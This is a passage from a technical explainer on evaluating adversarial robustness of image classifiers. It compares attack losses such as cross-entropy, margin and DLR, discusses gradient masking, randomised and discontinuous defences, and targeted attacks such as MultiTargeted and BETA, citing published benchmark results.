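The loss function may not have caused all of these failures. Liu and colleagues argue that PGD maximized the wrong objective, as in the linear example. But PGD may also have missed a misclassified point with a higher cross-entropy than the point it returned, in which case a better search on the same loss would have succeeded. Starting PGD from the adversarial example that C&W found could separate the two causes. The original search was at fault if the loss rises above PGD's original value while the prediction stays wrong, and the loss function was at fault if increasing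 the loss makes the prediction correct again.

Liu and colleagues have some evidence for their explanation, since SDM failed on only 20 of the 190 images. However, SDM changes the search as well as the loss, because it works in stages and starts each one from the previous stage's result.

For PGD and APGD, the practical effect seems small. Both attacks usually maximise cross-entropy, so both can stop at an example that has high loss but is still classified correctly, which makes the reported robust accuracy too high. APGD would rank below PGD only if it failed on images that PGD breaks. In Liu and colleagues' test on the ResNet-34, this happened on fewer than 0.03% of images.

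### When the average misleads

An average can rank two attacks wrongly even if every individual loss is unambiguous. Take ten images and a ten-class network:

| Attack | Images broken | Loss on each | Images not broken | Loss on each | Mean loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 8.0 | 5 | 0.6 | 4.30 | 50% |
| B | 7 | 2.5 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.93 | 30% |

Attack B is stronger by 20 percentage points, but its mean loss is less than half of A's. None of these images is a high-loss non-adversarial example, because a loss of 0.6 guarantees a correct prediction and losses of 2.5 and 8 both guarantee an error. A's mean is higher because its successes reach a loss of 8, while B's reach only 2.5. A loss of 8 means the correct class has a probability of 0.03%, and a loss of 2.5 means 8.2%, but each counts as one error.

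The average margin loss has the same weakness. If A's five successes each had a margin of 8, B's seven each had a margin of 0.5, and every failure had a margin of −0.5, A would average 3.75 and B only 0.20.

An attack with a higher average loss may well be worse on the few images that decide robust accuracy, and comparing the attacks image by image would show this. B broke seven images and A broke five, so B must have broken at least two that A missed. On those images, B's loss was 2.5 and A's was 0.6.

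Capping each image's loss also helps in this case. If every loss above ln 10 (2.30) counts as ln 10, A's mean falls to 1.45 and B's to 1.79, which ranks the attacks correctly. The cap removes differences in loss among predictions that are certainly wrong. However, a loss between ln 2 and ln 10 doesn't determine whether the prediction is wrong, so the capped mean can still rank attacks incorrectly.

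This kind of reversal should be uncommon between PGD and APGD on the same loss. Each image has its own perturbation, so raising the loss on one image doesn't lower it on another. A better optimiser would normally raise the loss on both easy and hard images.

### Comparing losses across networks

In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization*, Bui, Le and colleagues (2023) looked at whether loss and attack success go together across different networks. They attacked four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks (a ResNet18, a VGG16, a GoogLeNet and an EfficientNet) with a single perturbation of each image that had to fool all four. They plotted each network's loss and the attack's success rate on it during the run.

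They tried three losses. With the margin loss, networks with a higher loss also had a higher attack success rate, and EfficientNet had the highest of both. They saw no clear relation between loss and success rate with cross-entropy or with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities have moved from those for the original image.

This is weak evidence about PGD and APGD because it compares four networks under the same attack, while an evaluator compares two attacks on the same network. Bui and colleagues accept that a higher loss brings more success within one architecture. With only four networks, the pattern for the margin loss could also be partly luck, since the margin, like cross-entropy, depends on the scale of a network's logits.

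The result matters more for attacks on several networks at once, because these attacks have to weight each network's loss. Bui and colleagues compared several ways to set the weights with cross-entropy. Giving all four losses equal weight fooled every network on 28.21% of images. Their own method, which shifts weight to the networks that the current image doesn't yet fool, fooled all four on 38.01%. The equal-weight attack had partly been raising losses on networks it had already fooled.

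### One perturbation, many pixels

The same conflict is much larger in semantic segmentation, where a network assigns every pixel a class, such as "road" or "sky". An attacker tries to make the network misclassify as many pixels as possible, and evaluators often report pixel accuracy, the share of pixels the network still gets right. The usual loss is the cross-entropy summed or averaged over all pixels. A single perturbation affects all of them, so raising the loss on some pixels can lower it on others.

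Suppose an image has 100 pixels and ten classes. The network already gets 60 pixels wrong, and the attacker can make one of two further changes:

| State | Pixels already wrong | Pixels still correct at the start | Total loss | Pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 at 3.0 | 40 at 0.4 | 196 | 40% |
| First change | 60 at 5.0 | 40 at 0.4 | 316 | 40% |
| Second change | 60 at 3.0 | 20 at 3.2 and 20 at 0.4 | 252 | 20% |

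The first change yields the higher loss but no new errors. The second halves pixel accuracy.

Cross-entropy also steers the search towards the first kind of change. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, examined the gradient of one pixel's cross-entropy with respect to its logits. Its entries are p_k for each wrong class k and p_y − 1 for the correct class. They show that its squared length g² satisfies

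K/(K − 1) · (1 − p_y)² ≤ g² ≤ (1 − p_y)² + (1 − p_y)

Both bounds rise as p_y falls, so the most badly misclassified pixels influence the next step most. The upper bound can be tightened to 2(1 − p_y)², because the squares of the wrong-class probabilities add up to at most the square of their sum. The length g therefore lies between 1 and 1.42 times (1 − p_y). A safely correct pixel with p_y = 0.9 has a gradient of length 0.10 to 0.14. At p_y = 0.01, the length is 0.99 to 1.40, about ten times as much. A pixel's influence also depends on how strongly each logit responds to the input.

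Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, had already noted that a larger loss makes misclassification more likely for an image classifier but doesn't necessarily produce more wrong pixels in segmentation. They split the loss into one sum over the correct pixels and another over the wrong ones, and gave the two sums the weights 1 − λ and λ. At step t of T,

λ = (t − 1) / (2T)

So the first step uses only the correctly classified pixels, and by the end both groups have almost equal weight. Gu and colleagues tested this on an adversarially trained segmentation network with images from PASCAL VOC, a standard set of labelled photographs. During the attack, the loss from misclassified pixels dominated the total. SegPGD misclassified more pixels than PGD after the same number of steps, and those pixels accounted for a smaller share of its loss. This supports the explanation, although the smaller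 share doesn't by itself show that SegPGD's total loss was lower.

Leaving the misclassified pixels out of the loss didn't work well. Nothing kept them misclassified, so some became correct again after a few steps.

Croce and colleagues tried two other remedies. Masked cross-entropy drops every wrong pixel from the loss, and so accepts the risk that some will revert. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct label, reduces their influence gradually. From the derivative that Croce and colleagues give, its gradient for a pixel is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

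½ · p_y · ln(1 + 1/p_y)

The table shows the effect, using (1 − p_y) for the length of the cross-entropy gradient.

| Probability of the correct class | Cross-entropy gradient | Jensen–Shannon gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.034 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.137 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.108 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.023 |

The Jensen–Shannon gradient is largest for pixels near the decision boundary, where a small perturbation can change the prediction or keep it from changing back. It nearly vanishes for pixels that are already misclassified with high confidence.

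Croce and colleagues compared these losses with SegPGD on one of their own robust PASCAL VOC networks, which had 92.7% pixel accuracy without an attack. Each attack ran for 300 iterations.

| l-infinity limit | Pixel accuracy under SegPGD | Under Jensen–Shannon | Under masked cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 88.7% | 88.7% | 89.2% |
| 8/255 | 74.2% | 73.9% | 74.0% |
| 12/255 | 45.3% | 38.6% | 31.5% |

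At the largest limit, masked cross-entropy left almost 14 points less accuracy than SegPGD. The loss may not explain the whole gap, since SegPGD used fixed steps while the other two attacks used APGD with a perturbation limit that started larger and shrank during the run. The last two columns share an optimiser, so comparing them isolates the loss better. Masking was better at 12/255 and slightly worse at 4/255. Croce and colleagues conjecture that with a large limit, misclassified pixels end up far from the decision boundary and rarely revert, so the loss can safely leave them out, whereas with a small limit, many stay close to the boundary and still need to be included.

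Masking also reverses the usual link between loss and success. Once the network misclassifies a pixel, that pixel adds nothing to the loss, so an attack that fools the network on every pixel has a masked loss of zero, the lowest possible value. APGD would treat the drop in loss as a failed update and might halve its step size or return to an earlier, weaker point. Croce and colleagues therefore apply the mask only when computing the gradient, and use the unmasked loss to control APGD's search.

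## When is a low loss the result of a failed search?

An attack can attain a low loss even when the network has an adversarial example for every image. Croce and Hein evaluated one such CIFAR-10 network, which classifies 93.52% of unaltered images correctly. It still classified 89.48% correctly under APGD with cross-entropy, but none under APGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss. The 89.48% resulted from the first attack's poor search, so it is almost no evidence of how robust the network is.

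When PGD attains a low loss and APGD's is only slightly higher, both searches may have failed, yet an evaluator might take their agreement as a sign of robustness. Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients don't help an attack find them.

### How a confident prediction hides the gradient

The slope of cross-entropy is p_i with respect to each wrong-class logit and p_y − 1 with respect to the correct one. By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to the input is

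∇CE = (p_y − 1) · ∇z_y + sum of p_i · ∇z_i over the wrong classes i

The probabilities add up to one, so 1 − p_y is the sum of the wrong-class probabilities, and the formula becomes

∇CE = sum of p_i · (∇z_i − ∇z_y) over the wrong classes i

Each term of the gradient points in the direction that raises one wrong logit relative to the correct one, weighted by that wrong class's probability. If the correct class has a probability near 1, every weight is near 0, so the gradient is near 0 too.

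A network can reach this state without becoming more robust, because multiplying all its logits by a positive constant changes no prediction. The table shows this scaling for the logits (2, 1, 0), with the correct class first.

| Factor | Logits | Total probability of the wrong classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 0) | 0.335 |
| 10 | (20, 10, 0) | 4.5 × 10^-5 |
| 100 | (200, 100, 0) | 3.7 × 10^-44 |
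| 1,000 | (2000, 1000, 0) | 5 × 10^-435 |

In exact arithmetic this would do little harm. PGD discards the length of the gradient, so a tiny gradient would be as useful as a large one. The direction would change somewhat, because a larger factor shifts the weight towards the wrong class with the highest logit. That class has 73% of the weight at a factor of 1 and more than 99.99% at a factor of 10, where cross-entropy would give almost the same direction as the margin loss.

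Computers, however, usually run networks in single precision, a 32-bit number format whose smallest positive value is about 1.4 × 10^-45. Anything much smaller becomes zero (underflow). The sign of 10^-435 therefore changes from +1 to 0, and PGD leaves the pixel where it is.

If the whole gradient is zero at the start, APGD can't move away by adapting its step size, since any step size times zero is zero. It stays there, records no increase in the loss, and halves its step size at every checkpoint. PGD and APGD then both attain the loss at their shared starting point.

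### Dividing the logits by a constant

Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and each time ran 100 iterations of PGD with cross-entropy on 1,000 test images. The rescaling did not change the network's predictions, so its true robust accuracy was the same in all four tests. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Rescaling the logits alone made the attack far more effective.

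In their main evaluation, Croce and Hein left the logits unchanged. The network classified 81.30% of images correctly without an attack, 79.67% under APGD with cross-entropy, and 41.16% under APGD with the targeted DLR loss, which doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.17% under attack, so their evaluation had not relied on the failed search.

Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, showed that the gradient becomes exactly zero when the lead, the gap between the highest and second-highest logits, exceeds a threshold that depends on numerical precision. In single precision the threshold is about 103.28, which is minus the natural logarithm of the smallest positive number the format can represent. It is 16.64 in half precision (16 bits) and 744.44 in double precision (64 bits). The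 leads on the Atzmon network run into the thousands, so PGD would have failed even in double precision. Dividing the logits by 1,000 turns a lead of 20,000 into 20, well below the single-precision threshold.

Rounding can distort the direction much earlier. Single precision rounds numbers within about 3 × 10^-8 below 1 up to 1. With two classes, p_y gets that close to 1 when the correct logit leads by about 17. If the software then computes p_y − 1 by subtraction, it gets zero, although the wrong-class probability is still positive. The step will raise the wrong logit without accounting for the correct one.

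### Ordinary networks have the problem too

A search can fail even without a defence or any intention to mislead. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, studied conventionally trained networks and found that many images that survived a one-step FGSM attack had a cross-entropy below 10^-8. Large weights inflate the logits and therefore the gaps between them, so training without a penalty on large weights makes the problem worse.

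Lee and Chandrakasan tried two remedies: dividing the logits by a constant, and aiming the attack at the second most likely class. Aiming at that class usually worked better. The loss with respect to it is large when the network is confident, so its gradient doesn't vanish. On a small CIFAR-10 network with a perturbation limit of 4/255, PGD left 6.26% robust accuracy. Attacking the surviving images again with the new target reduced this to 0.10%, even though the original PGD alone had as many starts as the two attacks combined. The effect was usually smaller. On a larger CIFAR-10 network, for example, ordinary PGD had already left only 0.02%.

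In a more recent case, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (*Busting the Paper Ballot*, 2025) trained networks to decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. PGD and APGD failed on the three convolutional networks, some of which kept a robust accuracy above zero even when the attacker could change the image without limit. Real robustness can't explain that, since such an attacker could replace a blank bubble with a filled one. Mahmood and colleagues traced the failure to numerical errors that turned gradients into zeros, and avoided it by using a loss based on the difference between the two logits.

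The task has only two classes, so a higher cross-entropy always means a larger margin. The loss ranked the images correctly, and the attacks failed only because they couldn't maximize it. Lee and Chandrakasan had already found gradient masking in undefended networks, although Mahmood and colleagues believed that all earlier cases came from defences.

### How much do rounding errors explain?

Yu and Xu claim more broadly that rounding errors weaken PGD even on networks whose leads are far too small to cause underflow. At every step, they divide the logits by the current lead, treating the lead as a constant, and then compute cross-entropy as usual. This reduced robust accuracy from 79.12% to 40.06% on the Atzmon network, and from 61.43% to 53.85% on a network trained with hypersphere embedding, whose leads were all below 1.

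The gain on the Atzmon network fits the underflow explanation, but rounding explains the other gain less convincingly. Even in exact arithmetic, dividing the logits by the lead changes how much weight each wrong class gets in the gradient. With a lead of 0.5, it doubles every logit and shifts weight towards the highest wrong class. That alone could strengthen the attack, because ordinary cross-entropy on such a network spreads the weight over many classes.

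Yu and Xu's own test of number formats also suggests that rounding errors were not the main problem on the TRADES network they attacked. PGD's result hardly changed between half, single and double precision. Double precision makes rounding errors about 500 million times smaller than single precision does, so if those errors had been weakening PGD, the attack should have become noticeably stronger. Yu and Xu conclude from the test that extra precision is no solution.

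Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the fixed scale with one that they recalculate at each step. They derive an upper bound on the relative error of the gradient and choose the scale that minimises it. While the prediction is still correct, this means maximising

c · (1 − p_y)

where c is the factor that multiplies the logits and p_y is the correct class's probability after rescaling. A small c makes the first factor small, and a large c makes the second one small. With two classes, the best choice makes the rescaled lead about 1.28, close to the value of 1 that Yu and Xu had found by experiment. The new scale lowered robust accuracy by only a few hundredths of a percentage point on most networks and raised it slightly on two ImageNet networks.

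### When the loss is full of jumps

An accurate gradient can also be useless to an attack. The defence k-winners-take-all, by Xiao and colleagues, keeps the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, which makes the logits jump. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the margin along a random direction and found several flat stretches separated by jumps, all within a change of 0.1% to the input. A typical PGD step of 2/255 is about 0.8% of the pixel range, so it crosses many jumps that aren't reflected in the gradient at its starting point.

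The function that rounds x down to one decimal place illustrates the difficulty in one dimension. It rises from 0 to 1 as x does, but its slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined. Comparing the function's values at two points a few steps apart does show in which direction it increases.

Croce and Hein evaluated a CIFAR-10 network with this defence under the same limit as the Atzmon network, 0.031. The table compares the two. FAB uses the gradients of the logits, while Square Attack makes random changes and needs no gradients.

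| Attack | Atzmon network | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.30% | 79.28% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 79.67% | 39.99% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 41.16% | 32.34% |
| FAB, targeted | 40.73% | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 47.99% | 20.44% |
| All four combined | 40.22% | 18.50% |

On the Atzmon network, changing the loss was enough to make APGD succeed. On the k-winners-take-all network, it helped by less than eight points, because both losses depend on the same discontinuous logits. Even the better of the two APGD attacks, which used targeted DLR, missed many adversarial examples that a random search found.

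The Square Attack run with 5,000 queries and one restart was also an incomplete search. When Croce and Hein reran it with 10,000 queries and ten restarts, robust accuracy fell to 8.0% on 500 images, compared with the 52.4% that Xiao and colleagues had reported.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked two other networks with this defence at 8/255. When they first ran PGD for 400 steps, the cross-entropy loss fluctuated strongly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. When the loss fluctuates like this, the highest value in a run may come from one lucky jump instead of steady progress.

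They then took 100 steps, estimating the average slope around each point from 20,000 random perturbations. Robust accuracy fell to 0% on the ordinary network, where the defence's paper had claimed 13.1%, and to 0.16% on the adversarially trained one, where it had claimed 50.0%. Their text proposes estimating slopes from differences in the loss, as in the staircase example, but their printed formula averages gradients. Either way, the attack needs about two million evaluations per image, so an evaluator with an ordinary budget of 100 gradient steps would have had little chance of matching it.

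### When the same image gets a different loss each time

Some defences add randomness, for instance by randomly altering the image before classifying it. The loss then depends on the random draw r as well as on the image. A single pass through the network gives a noisy loss value, and an attack that keeps its highest value tends to keep one inflated by a favourable draw.

Suppose an attack makes no progress and its scores are independent draws from one normal distribution. The highest of 100 scores will on average lie about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2. A longer run would therefore attain a higher loss without having found a better image. The noise would also make APGD almost certain to halve its step size at the first checkpoint of a 100-step run, because each score would beat the previous one only about half the time.

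The usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which follows the gradient of the average loss over the random draws:

∇E[L(x′, r)] ≈ (1/n) · (∇L(x′, r_1) + … + ∇L(x′, r_n))

Averaging n independent passes reduces the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of √n. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step, which cuts the noise by a factor of about 4.5 but takes 20 times the computation. APGD can also average the loss over the same passes, so that noise has less effect on when it halves its step size and which point it selects as best.

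They used this method to test ME-Net, a defence that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. On its adversarially trained version, APGD left 30.1% robust accuracy with cross-entropy and 31.9% with DLR, compared with the 52.8% reported in the defence's paper. They classified each altered image five times and averaged the results to avoid counting errors that occurred by chance.

Chance errors can be common. Tramèr and colleagues studied a generative classifier that misclassified unaltered images in 5% to 10% of passes. At 5% per pass, someone who submits the same image 14 times has about an even chance of seeing at least one error without any search. With a randomised classifier, the attacker also has a reason to continue past the decision boundary, because a larger margin makes the next pass more likely to be wrong too.

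Averaging doesn't help if the attack optimizes the wrong objective. Tramèr and colleagues examined a detector that adds noise to an image and rejects it if the logits shift suspiciously. PGD with EOT had largely failed against it, because PGD produces unusually confident errors, which the detector catches. The team instead used EOT to make an altered image's logits match those of an ordinary image from another class. Every altered image then fooled the classifier and evaded the detector.

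### Logit pairing and the default settings

In the earlier cases, the evaluator needed a different loss, a different kind of search or many more passes. With logit pairing, changing PGD's settings was enough to change the conclusion about the defence, as Mosbach and colleagues showed on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, more steps and restarts reversed the ranking of two defences. The perturbation limit was 16/255, and step sizes were also in units of 1/255.

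| Training method | 10 steps of 2 | 400 steps of 4 | 400 steps of 4, 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

Logit squeezing looked 11 points more robust than adversarial training with the default settings in the first column, but it was 5 points less robust under the strongest attack. An evaluator who used only a weak attack would have chosen the less robust defence.

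Mosbach and colleagues plotted the cross-entropy around individual images and found that these training methods can create many local maxima, where PGD gets stuck even though the gradients are neither zero nor random. SPSA, which estimates gradients from loss values, did not solve this because it climbs the same surface and can also get stuck at poor local maxima. On MNIST, logit squeezing had 54.1% robust accuracy under SPSA but 5.0% under PGD with many restarts.

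Adversarial logit pairing, a third variant, which trains on adversarial examples, did better, with some of its CIFAR-10 networks keeping about 10% robust accuracy under the strongest attack. Mosbach and colleagues did not settle whether this was real robustness or another effect of a distorted loss surface.

### A recent case: training by reward

In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, 2026), the training method hindered the search. During training, the network picks a class for each image, partly at random, and gets a reward if the class is correct. Zou and colleagues compared a six-layer CIFAR-10 network trained this way with one trained conventionally. Their PGD attack ran for 250 steps under an l2 limit of 7.0, 14 times the usual limit and large enough to change every pixel value by 32/255.

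| Attack | Conventional training | Training by reward |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on the network itself | 5.00% | 55.77% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 15.42% | 16.71% |
| Square Attack | 11.6% | 11.96% |
| Images that PGD made on the conventional network | 5.81% | 8.29% |
| Images that PGD made on the reward-trained network | 48.45% | 48.84% |

The improvement appeared to be 51 points when measured with PGD alone, but was almost zero with APGD and Square Attack. These two attacks may have used a different perturbation limit from PGD, so their results are best used to compare the two networks with each other. They also don't prove that APGD's step-size rule caused the difference from PGD's result, since a different limit could have contributed.

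The transferred images are better evidence. Zou and colleagues used PGD to make images on the conventional network and showed them to the reward-trained one, which classified only 8.29% correctly. When PGD used the reward-trained network's own gradients in the same test, that network classified 48.84% correctly, so PGD had missed adversarial examples that existed.

Zou and colleagues also measured how the gradient changed during the attack. On the conventional network, consecutive gradients pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. On the reward-trained network, it was about −0.2, so successive steps partly undid each other. The reward-trained network's gradients were also shorter, at about 0.1 compared with 0.6, but this is weaker evidence because gradient length depends on the scale of the logits.

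Combining reward training with adversarial training gave a more durable improvement. The combined network had 32.41% robust accuracy under Square Attack, compared with 19.55% for adversarial training alone. Square Attack uses no gradients, so unhelpful gradients can't directly explain that difference, although a flatter loss could still slow a random search.

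## Which loss should the attack maximise?

In several of these failed searches, switching to a different loss was enough to find the adversarial examples that the attack had missed. Raising a useful loss should bring the input closer to misclassification, and gradient ascent should be able to raise it. The 0-1 loss meets only the first condition. Cross-entropy usually meets the second, but its maximum can be at an input that the network still classifies correctly, and its gradient can vanish when the network is very confident. The margin loss is always positive when the input is misclassified and negative when it is classified correctly, but an attack can still get stuck while maximising it.

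### The difference of logits ratio

Croce and Hein designed the DLR loss so that the scale of the logits would not matter. Let r_1 ≥ r_2 ≥ r_3 ≥ … be the logits in descending order. The loss divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits:

DLR = ((largest z_i with i ≠ y) − z_y) / (r_1 − r_3)

A targeted version aims at one wrong class t:

Targeted DLR = (z_t − z_y) / (r_1 − (r_3 + r_4)/2)

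The table shows the effect of multiplying all of a network's logits by ten. The first class is correct and the second is the target.

| Logits | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0, −1) | 0.44 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| (20, 10, 0, −10) | 0.000045 | −10 | −0.5 | −0.4 |

Multiplying the logits by ten scales the numerator and denominator of each ratio by the same factor, so both DLR values stay the same. The margin loss changes, but this rarely hurts an attack, because its gradient becomes ten times longer and PGD and APGD discard the gradient's length.

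The denominator of DLR also affects which points the attack favours. If the third logit in (2, 1, 0) falls to −2, DLR rises from −0.5 to −0.25, although the margin stays at −1. Croce and Hein intended the loss to favour points where one wrong class is close to the correct one and the others are well behind, because they expected this to help change the decision.

DLR can be a poor measure of how close a correct prediction is to the decision boundary. The logits (2, 1.9, 1.9) are much closer to a mistake than (2, 1, 0), but their DLR is −1, the lowest possible for a correct prediction. Like the margin loss, though, DLR is positive exactly when the network is wrong.

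Targeted DLR needs a different denominator. With r_1 − r_3, the ratio would equal −1 wherever the correct class ranks first and the target third, so its gradient there would be zero. Replacing r_3 with the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits avoids this. These denominators require at least three classes for DLR and four for targeted DLR.

### Defences where the loss decided the result

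The most extreme case is the CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues (2020), who had reported a robust accuracy of 31.4%. Its robust accuracy under APGD was 89.48% with cross-entropy and zero with targeted DLR. Untargeted DLR reduced it to 0.49%, so almost all of the difference came from changing the loss rather than from targeting particular classes.

The table compares this network with four others from Croce and Hein's evaluation. APGD used five restarts of 100 iterations with each untargeted loss, and one run of 100 iterations for each of nine target classes with the targeted DLR loss.

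| CIFAR-10 defence | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 85.58% | under 0.2% | 0.49% | 0.00% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 67.77% | about 64% | 36.58% | 29.73% |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 69.36% | about 64% | 49.40% | 37.54% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 78.94% | about 40% | 44.50% | 41.16% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.56% | about 46% | 46.03% | 44.28% |

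On the network with bilateral adversarial training, robust accuracy was about 27 points higher under APGD with the margin loss than with DLR. Both losses are positive exactly when the network misclassifies the image, so maximising either one exactly would find adversarial examples for the same images. The gap must therefore come from how well APGD could raise each loss. On Atzmon and colleagues' network, the margin loss was instead stronger than DLR, by more than four points. On Mądry and colleagues' network, cross-entropy was the strongest of the three untargeted losses.

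Croce and Hein also found cross-entropy stronger than DLR in all nine of their tests on randomised defences, by 0.6 to 5.4 points. They suggest that lowering the network's confidence in the correct class makes an error more likely to recur the next time the network classifies the image. This is plausible, but six of the nine tests involve one family of generative classifiers and reuse images made on just one version. Those six include the largest gaps, and Croce and Hein note that randomness had little influence on these classifiers, so something else may explain much of cross-entropy's lead.

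### One search for each wrong class

The margin loss follows whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit, and that class may be one the attack can never push past the correct one. Gowal and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier that has one input and three classes. With numbers chosen here, let the input change x range from −1 to 1, and let the two wrong classes have the margins

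z_1 − z_0 = 0.8x − 1

z_2 − z_0 = −1.2x − 1

where class 0 is correct. The first margin never exceeds −0.2, but the second reaches +0.2 at x = −1. For positive x, class 1 is the closer rival, so an attack on the ordinary margin loss climbs to x = 1 and fails. It succeeds only if it starts at a negative x. With two random starts, it therefore finds the adversarial example 75% of the time.

Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack uses a separate run for each wrong class t to maximise z_t − z_y. In the example, the run for class 2 moves left from any starting point, so two runs always succeed. Gowal and colleagues also tested a million random linear classifiers of this kind. PGD with the margin loss and two restarts succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs that had an adversarial example, and on 92.39% of those where only one wrong class could be reached, while MultiTargeted succeeded on all of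 them.

For a linear model and a convex feasible set, one targeted run per wrong class provably finds the best attack, because each targeted margin is then linear and has no poor local peaks on the set. The ordinary margin loss is the largest of several linear functions, so it can have a separate peak for each wrong class.

Deep networks aren't linear, and Gowal and colleagues constructed cases in which the ordinary margin loss does better than MultiTargeted. They expected MultiTargeted to work well when a network is almost linear near each image, as adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks tend to be. The table compares MultiTargeted with tuned PGD for the same number of gradient evaluations.

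| Network | Robust accuracy under PGD | Under MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 88.21% | 88.43% |

The MNIST network was the least linear of the networks examined, and for that network it was slightly better to use the runs for random restarts with a single loss. Two ImageNet defences, a network with added denoising blocks and a standard one, had different robust accuracies under ordinary PGD but about the same accuracy under MultiTargeted.

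Targeted DLR applies the same idea to APGD. In Croce and Hein's tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it lowered robust accuracy more than untargeted DLR did on 35 of 36 networks, sometimes by more than 12 points. Part of the gain may come from extra computation, since the targeted attack ran for 900 iterations and the untargeted one for 500. On MNIST, untargeted DLR was stronger on six of nine networks.

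In these evaluations, an attack succeeds as soon as any wrong class beats the correct one. The task is harder if an attacker needs one particular class to win. Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Gradient Descent*, found that APGD can then stall on a version of the margin loss that pushes down only the target's strongest rival. In one CIFAR-10 run, two other classes took turns in the lead and the target never overtook them. Lin and colleagues instead minimise the sum of

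max(0, z_i + δ − z_t)

over all classes i, where δ is a tiny constant. This pushes down every logit above the target's at once. With this loss, APGD found on average 0.5% to 12.3% more targeted adversarial examples, depending on the model and dataset. The older loss also measured success correctly, but it was harder to optimise.

### What exact maximisation would guarantee

Robey and colleagues prove a result that holds for any network. Let

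M_j(x′) = z_j − z_y

be the targeted margin of wrong class j at the point x′. Suppose an attacker finds the highest value of M_j over all wrong classes and the whole feasible set. By their Proposition 1, if this value is positive, the point where it occurs is an adversarial example. If it is zero or negative, no adversarial example exists. Both claims follow from the sign of the margin.

Gowal and colleagues showed that gradient ascent reaches the maximum, but only for linear models. Robey and colleagues' proposition covers all networks because they assume that the attacker has already reached the maximum. The highest of the targeted maxima is also the maximum of the untargeted loss, so the proposition gives no reason to prefer targeted search over the ordinary margin loss, and targeting helps only because real searches can miss that maximum.

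If the search is only local, the second claim no longer holds. Each of the K − 1 runs may have stopped at a local maximum below the global one, so a negative result doesn't rule out an adversarial example.

The guarantee also requires a run for every wrong class, which is nine runs for CIFAR-10 but 999 for ImageNet. Croce and Hein's targeted attacks therefore use only the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. Such an attack may miss an adversarial example that the model assigns to a class outside those nine, even if it maximises each targeted margin exactly.

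Robey and colleagues based an attack called BETA (best targeted attack) on the proposition. It keeps one altered image for each wrong class, raises that class's margin for a fixed number of steps, and returns the image with the largest margin. They raised the margins with RMSprop, a standard optimiser that divides each part of the gradient by a running measure of its recent size.

On a WideResNet-28-10, a common CIFAR-10 architecture, BETA left 67.37% robust accuracy and targeted APGD left 67.33%, both with 30 steps per class. The full AutoAttack left 67.31%. On all nine leaderboard networks tested, BETA was within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack, and targeted APGD was as strong as BETA or slightly stronger.

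BETA and targeted APGD use different losses and optimisers, yet their results were almost identical. On well-trained robust networks like these, running a separate search for each wrong class seems to matter more than the exact loss formula or step-size rule.

### Starting with cross-entropy

Targeted search takes a lot of computation, so Al-Najjar and Jelasity, in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, tried to get similar results from a single untargeted run. They used the cross-entropy gradient for APGD's first step and DLR from then on. They also tested the reverse order and a version that switches to DLR a few steps later. The table gives their results for the same architecture and training method as in Robey and colleagues' test.

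| APGD version | Robust accuracy | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.28% | 272 |
| DLR, then cross-entropy | 69.55% | 274 |
| DLR | 68.23% | 276 |
| Cross-entropy, then DLR | 67.67% | 276 |
| Cross-entropy, extra steps, then DLR | 67.44% | 275 |
| Targeted DLR | 67.29% | 1,938 |

The best hybrid came within 0.15 points of targeted APGD in about a seventh of the time. It beat plain DLR on all 12 networks tested. It was within 0.2 points of targeted APGD on 11 of them and 0.7 points behind on the other, a network for photographs of house numbers.

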